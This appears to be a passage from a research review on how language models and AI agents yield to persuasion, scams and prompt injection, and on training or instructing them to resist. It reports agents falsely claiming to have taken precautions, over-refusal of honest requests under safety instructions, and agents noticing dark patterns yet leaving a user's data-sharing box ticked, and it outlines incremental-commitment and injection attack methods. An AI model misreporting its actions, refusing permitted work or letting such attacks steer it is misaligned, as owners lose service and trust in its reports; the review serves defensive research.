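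The attacks mixed authority, urgency, emotion and escalating requests, so the results can't show which tactics the stronger models resist. He and colleagues do describe a recurring failure that hints at a weakness to incremental commitment. An AI agent pays a trivial fee, such as ¥50, and then goes on to pay ¥3,000 or more, judging each request separately. The agent would have to keep track of the sequence of requests to notice the pattern, which is also why people find the tactic hard to recognize.

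AI agents also rarely checked claims, verifying on average about 14.5 percent of those that called for it. GPT-6 verified 13.8 percent. Attacks succeeded much more often at the difficulty level where checking became impossible. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that being able to check is the main defense, but the attacker also knew far more about the user at that level, which could account for some of the rise. Some AI agents said they had taken precautions when they hadn't, and an owner who reads "I have already called the police" may stop worrying too soon. Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times across the 160 tasks to have done something it had not done.

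He and colleagues included honest requests, so their results can be used to estimate discrimination. GPT-5.4 refused 45 percent of these requests, and the researchers attribute its low failure rate to blanket refusal. Their figures suggest that this is only partly right, because GPT-5.4 withstood 81.9 percent of the attacks, most of which involved several requests. Adding safety instructions raised that to 99.4 percent, but it also raised refusals of honest requests to 55 percent, which would make an assistant impractical. By the formula in the first section, d' rose from about 1.0 to 2.4, so the instructions seem to have improved discrimination as well as increasing suspicion. These values are rough because the set of honest requests was probably small and d' is imprecise when a rate is so close to 100 percent.

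The protection also carried over poorly to prompt injection, in which the attacker adds direct commands aimed at the AI agent. With the safety instructions, these attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 45.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent without them. When the attacker relied on persuasion alone, the success rate with the instructions was only 0.6 percent. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded less often when the attacker added commands (15.6 percent, down from 35.0), perhaps because the commands made the attack easier to recognize.

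Findings from small models therefore carry over only partly to leading ones. Meincke and colleagues' results make it likely that persuasion also affects stronger commercial models, but the size of an effect in Qwen3-4B is a poor guide to its size in GPT-6. Boots also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which leading models normally use for difficult work. Boots's advice to have a separate program check permission applies to both strong and weak models.

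### Human psychology or patterns in text

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these effects. Meincke and colleagues call them "parahuman," meaning that models respond to social influence much as people do, but without human experience or understanding. They suspect that models pick up these responses in training, as they learn to continue human writing in which people repeatedly defer to experts and keep their commitments. Further training rewards answers that people find cooperative.

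This explanation is itself about patterns in text, so the two accounts are less opposed than they seem. A model could reproduce the results of psychology experiments on people without anything like a wish to appear consistent. The resemblance matters in practice if it is close enough for research on people to predict what models will do, and vice versa.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that when models' answers match people's on one set of questions, there is no theoretical reason to expect a match on others. When researchers reworded moral scenarios, the models' answers no longer consistently matched those of people. Persuasion research is vulnerable to this problem because a tactic always depends on wording. Boots also cautions that the appeal to an earlier agreement may have worked because it made the request read more like an instruction, and that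 without human participants the experiment can't show that people and models respond alike.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared language models with people directly. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply changed their view.

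The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappa between 0.079 and 0.178. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, the share of matching judgments is (1 + kappa)/2, or between 54 and 59 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters most. The models accepted purely emotional appeals 24 percent of the time on average, compared with 42 percent for the posters, but only about 60 replies were of this type. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility, of which there were about 900, persuaded the models 66 percent of the time and the posters 57 percent.

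Another person reading the same reply might also have predicted the poster's reaction badly, so low agreement with one poster doesn't prove that models differ from people in general. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well other people would do. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, which suggests that they share tendencies of their own. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more likely to say that the reply had failed. People tend to make the opposite error, known as the illusion of invulnerability, and think others are easier to persuade than themselves.

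Similar average effects in models and people are weak evidence of a shared psychology. A stricter test would be whether models also show the exceptions found in people. For example, people who grant a small favor become less likely to grant a larger one if the same person asks immediately, and people who see through flattery may come to like the flatterer a few days later. If models merely continue familiar patterns, there is no obvious reason to expect either exception, unless the training text happens to describe it. Until researchers know whether models share such exceptions, they shouldn't use models in place of people to test whether a lesson in persuasion tactics works.

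## Training language models to identify tactics

Researchers can also train language models to identify persuasion tactics through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The examples can be hundreds of persuasive messages, each paired with the reply the model should have given. Unlike the many hospital employees who closed their phishing training after 10 seconds, a model can't skip the examples, and what it learns doesn't fade over six months. But it might learn to handle only the tactics in those examples, or to reject every argument.

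### Four hundred lessons in holding firm

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) fine-tuned six models to name the tactic in a message and keep the correct answer. The yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research, and whether a short text was implicitly hateful. Each model first answered without pressure and, if it was right, received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. The messages repeated the wrong answer or supported it with invented evidence, credentials or emotional stories. In some versions, the researchers also added details such as polite wording, extra statistics, or a note giving the source a supervisory role. In others, they changed the model's instructions, for example by telling it that it had low self-esteem.

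Huang and colleagues trained each model on 400 cases in which it had given up a correct answer. The target reply stated the correct answer, named a tactic, described the tactic as rhetoric rather than evidence, and repeated the answer. They then tested the model on 100 cases with different questions. The table shows how many correct answers each model kept through all four messages. The middle column gives the results for models without this training that were only told to maintain correct answers when they met persuasive arguments.

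| Model | No defense | General instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini almost immune but barely helped Llama-70B. The training method could explain part of the difference, because the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the others with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. But Mistral and the Llama models responded very differently to that same technique, and nobody knows why. The figure for the fine-tuned Qwen-72B isn't quite comparable with the others because that model faced only messages without the extra tactics. All six models date from 2024, so today's leading models might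 respond differently.

### What the names contributed

The general instruction didn't name any tactic, yet it accounts for 34.9 of the 38.5 points that GPT-4o-mini gained from fine-tuning. For Llama-70B, it was the only defense that helped. For Mistral, it accounts for 36.4 of 43.6 points, but this figure is uncertain. A breakdown in the paper's appendix averages to about 49 percent with no defense and 63 percent with the instruction, which would mean the instruction accounts for a little under half of the gain.

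Every fine-tuning example also began with an instruction of the same kind, to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments, social pressure or rhetorical tactics. The fine-tuning therefore combined practice in holding an answer, practice in naming tactics, and a reminder to hold the answer. To find out what the naming added, the researchers would have needed to train another set of models on the same conversations with the tactic names left out.

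Some of the names were also wrong, because the labels were based on each message's experimental condition, not its content. In one example, an invented botanist named Dr. Emily Chen vouches for a false claim about plant cells. This is a clear case of false authority, but the reply the model had to learn calls it "strategic repetition." In another, the message analyzes the wording of a customer's complaint without citing anybody, and the reply calls this an appeal to a highly authoritative source. GPT-4o-mini still went from 95.0 to 98.6 percent after training on examples like these, so it probably didn't matter much whether the names were right.

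Huang and colleagues split their data only by question and checked that no question appeared in both training and testing. The training examples came from all seven conditions, so the test could not show whether the learning carried over to a tactic left out of training. The results show that some models could apply the lesson to new questions, much as the students in the false-authority experiments could apply theirs to new advertisements.

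The researchers also didn't test whether a fine-tuned model would accept an honest correction. Every argument in the training data supported a wrong answer, so a model could have done perfectly by ignoring them all. One example asks whether the Golden State Warriors are from San Francisco, with "yes" as the correct answer. The opposing argument is that the basketball team began in Philadelphia, moved to San Francisco in 1962, and changed its name in 1971 to represent the whole state. These facts are true and relevant to a question that has no very clear answer, but the model had to learn to label the argument a rhetorical technique.

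### Asking the question again

To check whether a model had been persuaded, Huang and colleagues asked it the original question again rather than relying on its reply to the persuasive message. They allowed only "yes" or "no" and read the answer from the probabilities that the model assigned to the first word. They left this exchange out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect the next round.

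They did this because a model's reply can reject an argument while its answer changes, or accept an argument while its answer stays the same. In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini correctly said that smoking, diabetes and other risk factors do not affect women's and men's chances of a heart attack equally. After an emotional message about a family losing a mother or sister, it replied "yes" and praised the point, but the separate check showed a change only after the next message. In another conversation, it first agreed that the film *The Terminal* was based on a true story. Its replies to the persuader then began with "no" but described the real refugee who inspired the film, so anyone scoring them would have had to guess whether to count the "no" or the description.

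The precaution matters even more after fine-tuning, because every training example ends with a statement that the model is keeping its answer. A model could learn to produce that statement without becoming any harder to persuade. Some AI agents in the simulated scams claimed to have taken precautions when they hadn't, so an owner shouldn't accept such statements as evidence.

One drawback of a one-word check is that the model can't think before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can't finish their reasoning, caving in to wrong objections and correcting their own mistakes behave like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When models have room to reason, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A model that normally reasons at length might therefore resist better in ordinary use than in a one-word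 check.

### Training on honest corrections too

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD with 1,300 multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and 946 about safety, where the correct choice is the safe one. If a model gets a question right, it then receives three messages arguing for a wrong answer. Otherwise, it receives three arguing for the right one.

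The misleading and corrective messages use the same seven approaches: bare repetition, evidence, logic, experts, institutions, positive emotions and negative emotions. Even a model that identified every approach correctly could not tell from the approach alone which messages to believe.

GPT-4o abandoned 51 percent of its correct answers to the knowledge questions and accepted 85 percent of the corrections. The paper's headline figure for the model, 27 percent accuracy under misleading persuasion, looks worse because it also counts the questions GPT-4o got wrong before any persuasion.

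Tan and colleagues then tried to improve a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely. They trained one version only on misleading messages, and it learned to refute them. They trained another version, using a method they call Holistic DPO, on valid corrections too, and it learned to accept those. They also tested a model without this training, which they instructed to be cautious and critical but to accept correct information.

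| Defense | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious instruction | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Training to resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced training | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

The model in the third row had become more resistant to corrections as well as to misleading messages, which a test of resistance alone would have missed. I calculated d' with the formula in the first section, treating misleading messages as frauds and corrections as honest offers. On the knowledge questions, it was 0.41 before resist-only training and 0.44 after it, and balanced training raised it only to 0.62. On the safety questions, resist-only training raised d' from −1.00 to 0.22, and balanced training raised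 it to 1.61. The starting value was negative because the untrained model gave up safe answers more readily than it adopted them. These values are rough because a model may be more confident in its correct answers than in its mistakes, which would raise d' even if it ignored the arguments.

Balanced training may have worked better on safety questions than on knowledge questions because a model can learn to choose the harmless option whatever anyone argues. Its accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion did rise from 72 to 89 percent. Correct answers about chemistry and law have no common feature that a model could learn to pick out. Llama-3.1-8B initially got only 37 percent of the knowledge questions right, and practice in arguing doesn't teach it the subjects.

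The amount of training also mattered. After training on a fifth of the resist-only examples, the model abandoned 72.1 percent of its correct knowledge answers and accepted 92.3 percent of corrections. Both results are slightly better than those from the full balanced training, which used about nine times as many examples. Some of the damage from one-sided training seems to come from training on too many examples.

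### Stubbornness in other models

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found the same conflict between resisting and accepting persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, they had pairs of models argue over trivia questions and used the conversations as training data. Models trained only to resist persuasion resisted too much. Models trained both to resist and to accept it averaged 63.9 percent accuracy on an even mixture of misleading and helpful messages, compared with 48.9 percent before training.

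The researchers also found that a balanced model mostly switched answers when it gave its own answer a low probability and the proposed answer a high one. How confident the speaker sounded mattered less. The model had not been trained to name tactics.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models respond to bare pushback, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?", and to real evidence, such as a reference note. Training small models to withstand the pushback often made them worse at using the evidence. In the most striking case, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 points less often on fact-checking questions, but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when it saw evidence. The same model improved on both measures when it was trained on questions about little-known people and things, so the conflict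 isn't inevitable. But the parts of the models involved in giving in to pushback overlapped substantially with those involved in using evidence, which helps explain why it is hard to reduce the first behavior without also reducing the second.

Newer models also show this pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also resisted suggestions from a source described as reliable, even though half of them were correct. It changed its answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less willing to follow reliable sources.

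### Detecting manipulation in conversations

A model could also read someone else's conversation and warn the target about manipulation tactics. Much of the research on this uses *MentalManip* (2024), a dataset of 4,000 dialogues from movie scripts. Annotators marked whether each dialogue contained manipulation, which technique the manipulator used, and which vulnerability it targeted. The paper includes one manipulative dialogue that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, failed to recognize as manipulative.

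Movie characters speak more dramatically than most people, and their manipulation has to be clear enough for an audience to follow. Later datasets use more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduced 220 reality-show conversations among several people, so a detector has to identify who is manipulating whom. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduced 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences.

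Detectors' accuracy depends heavily on the conversations they are tested on, so a single figure would be misleading. Researchers sometimes keep only the dialogues on which every annotator agreed, as *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024) did. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the doubtful cases, where a person would most want help. The categories were subtler for the chatbot replies that Smith and colleagues collected. A language model's labels for those replies hardly matched the researchers', and the researchers had trouble agreeing among themselves.

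In the intent-aware method, the model summarizes what each speaker wants before deciding whether the dialogue is manipulative. This approach seems sensible because motives mattered more than tactics in the flattery experiments.

Some manipulation can't be detected from the wording alone, because a false authority can use exactly the same words as a real one. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a first attempt to use language models to judge whether another model was manipulating someone. On factual questions, the judges were generally good at this when they could see the documents that supported the answer, but could not do it without them. A detector that reads only the conversation therefore has much less evidence than one that can look things up.

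A model that is good at detecting one tactic also isn't necessarily good at detecting another. *Proactive Defense* (2025) found that GPT models were better at spotting appeals to authority and false dilemmas, while Mistral was more sensitive to emotional manipulation. The paper recommends combining the models and training detectors on messages that mix several techniques.

### Recognizing a trick and going along with it

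Even a model that identifies tactics perfectly might be easy to persuade, because judging other people's conversations is a different task from taking part in one. The best evidence comes from AI agents that use websites on people's behalf. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested such agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are page designs that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The researchers read each agent's written reasoning to see whether it had noticed the dark pattern, and separately recorded whether the agent had avoided it.

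The agents often avoided a dark pattern without recognizing it, sometimes because they had taken a shortcut past it. They also recognized some dark patterns and did nothing about them. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a website had already ticked a box agreeing to share the user's information, but left it ticked. When another site slipped an item into the shopping cart, Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate and still proceeded to checkout. Recognition was least useful when acting on it would have taken extra steps.

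An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it, so a few of the agents that seemed unaware of the trick might have noticed it. But such omissions can't easily explain the ticked boxes, because the agents described them and still left them ticked. In the steps from knowing a tactic to resisting it, these agents saw the relevant feature but either didn't judge it unfair or didn't treat changing it as part of the job.

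*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) offers some evidence that detection can help when models are told to use it. The researchers told models to examine the logic and evidence in each message and to identify claims that were unsupported or purely rhetorical. The models were then persuaded less often, even those that had been easy to persuade. But the instruction also told models to be critical, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment, a general instruction to stick to correct answers had large effects without asking models to detect anything.

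Researchers do not yet seem to have tested directly whether models that are better at detecting manipulation are also harder to persuade. Comparing models wouldn't be enough, since a more capable model may be better at both detecting and resisting manipulation for unrelated reasons. A more informative test would be to show one model a set of messages as an observer, ask which are manipulative, and later send it the same messages as the target. If it gave in just as often to the messages it had flagged as to similar ones it had missed, detecting manipulation would not be helping it resist.

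### From false authority to incremental commitment

It is an open question whether a model trained to recognize false authority, this time with correct labels, would also resist incremental commitment, and there are decent arguments on both sides.

One reason to expect training on some tactics to help against others is that models often give way whatever the tactic. Across six models, Huang and colleagues counted 2,788 cases in which a model gave way on a question under all seven conditions, and only 389 in which it gave way under exactly one. Of those 389, 264 came from changes to the model's own instructions and 47 from the version with no extra tactic. Only the remaining 78 depended on one particular tactic in the source or wording of the message. In DuET-PD, the smaller models abandoned 76 percent of their correct answers when the persuader just repeated a claim, and appeals to authorities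 and experts worked no better. If models are generally too ready to accept what they are told, training that corrects this should help against almost any tactic.

Training might also teach a habit that applies beyond its examples. To reject a fake expert, a model can check whether the message gives any reason to think the claim is true. For the appeal to commitment that Boots tested, it could similarly check whether the earlier agreement gave permission for the new request. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced models seem to have learned something like this habit for factual answers.

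The overlapping parts inside the models are also evidence for transfer, including unwanted transfer. When Shapira and colleagues switched off a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. If training on false authority works through the same parts, it may also affect how models respond to incremental commitment and honest corrections.

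Recognizing the two tactics takes different skills. A model that has learned to check claims may find nothing wrong in a sequence of requests. It also has to connect each request with the earlier ones, which some of the AI agents in the simulated scams failed to do.

Most of the training described here teaches a model to keep its answer to a question rather than how to respond to requests for action. Holding firm is a poor defense against incremental commitment, which relies on the target staying consistent with what it has already agreed to. A model trained to hold firm might even become more likely to go along with a second request because it had agreed to the first. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to measure whether training makes models more susceptible to held-out tactics as well as less.

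A model may also learn something much narrower than the intended lesson. With 400 examples, it could learn to distrust the word "renowned" or a sentence that begins with a doctor's name. Llama-70B didn't learn to resist even the same tactics on new questions. A lesson on false experts led some people to miss a restrictive footnote, so training on one tactic might conceivably draw a model's attention away from others.

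Some resistance would probably carry over, because so much yielding has little to do with any particular tactic. There is less reason to expect the ability to name tactics to carry over, and almost none to expect better discrimination on sequences of requests. This is a guess from experiments designed for other purposes.

### An experiment that would decide it

A proper experiment would vary the tactic, the format and the honesty of the appeal separately. The tactic would be either the one in the training data or a held-out one, and the format either a single message or a sequence. Each appeal would also have an honest version, which the model should agree to. The table gives an example of each of the eight resulting kinds of test, for an AI agent that handles payments and letters.

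| Tactic and format | Dishonest version | Honest version |
|---|---|---|
| False authority (taught), one message | A stranger claims to be the finance director and approves a payment | The real finance director approves it, and the company directory confirms who she is |
| False authority (taught), sequence | A stranger gives the false title on Monday and relies on it on Thursday | The real director introduces herself on Monday and approves the payment on Thursday |
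| Incremental commitment (held out), one message | A message quotes the agent's agreement to draft a letter and says this covers sending it | The same message arrives, and the owner has approved sending the letter |
| Incremental commitment (held out), sequence | A seller asks for a small fee and then a large one that the owner never approved | A seller asks for a deposit and then for the balance that the owner agreed to pay |

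The second and third rows are needed because incremental commitment normally takes several messages and false authority normally takes one. If researchers compared only the natural versions, they couldn't tell whether a model failed because the tactic was new or because it had lost track of the conversation. Half of the models should train on incremental commitment, with false authority held out for testing, in case one tactic is harder to resist than the other.

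The most important comparison is between two groups of models trained on the same conversations to make the same decisions. In one group, the training replies name and explain the tactic, while in the control group they do neither. Both groups need honest examples, or they may just learn to refuse. A third group could train with the names shuffled so that most are wrong, as some were in Huang and colleagues' data. If the third group did as well as the first, the meaning of the names wouldn't matter.

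The researchers should record what each model does, such as whether it sends the payment, and ignore any output claiming that it resisted. They would need roughly 390 appeals of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of yielding from 60 to 50 percent. They should also repeat each training run several times, because results can vary widely between runs. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only training, accuracy before any persuasion had a standard deviation of 28 points across three runs.

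An invented result shows how to read such an experiment. Suppose that the models trained with names changed as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding to dishonest appeals, taught tactics | 60% | 10% |
| Yielding to dishonest appeals, held-out tactics | 60% | 50% |
| Accepting valid corrections | 80% | 55% |

Yielding fell by 50 points on the taught tactics and by 10 on the held-out ones. The share of the gain that transferred is

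(60 − 50) / (60 − 10) = 0.2,

or a fifth. A report that stopped there could fairly say that the training generalized a little.

But the models also rejected 45 percent of valid corrections after training, up from 20 percent. If that rate holds for corrections that use either kind of tactic, d' rose from 0.59 to 1.41 on the taught tactics but fell from 0.59 to 0.13 on the held-out ones. That fall would mean the models had become worse at telling honest appeals from dishonest ones on the held-out tactics, and general suspicion could explain all of the fifth of the improvement that transferred. After training, the models resisted 10 more of every 100 dishonest appeals that used a held-out tactic, but they also rejected 25 more of every 100 valid corrections. If dishonest appeals and valid corrections were equally common, the training would be worthwhile against held-out tactics only if yielding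 to a dishonest appeal did at least 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a valid correction.

The control group, trained without the tactics' names, shows whether naming them helped. If its rate also fell from 60 to 10 percent on the taught tactics and from 60 to 50 percent on the held-out ones, naming added nothing. If its rate stayed at 60 percent on the held-out tactics and it accepted just as many corrections as the group trained with names, naming produced that group's drop to 50 percent.

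The 50 percent could also be an average of two different results. Yielding might have fallen to 40 percent when the held-out tactic came in a single message and stayed at 60 percent when it came as a sequence. In that case, the models would have learned to resist an appeal that mentions an earlier agreement, but it would be as easy as before to lead them from a small payment to a large one.
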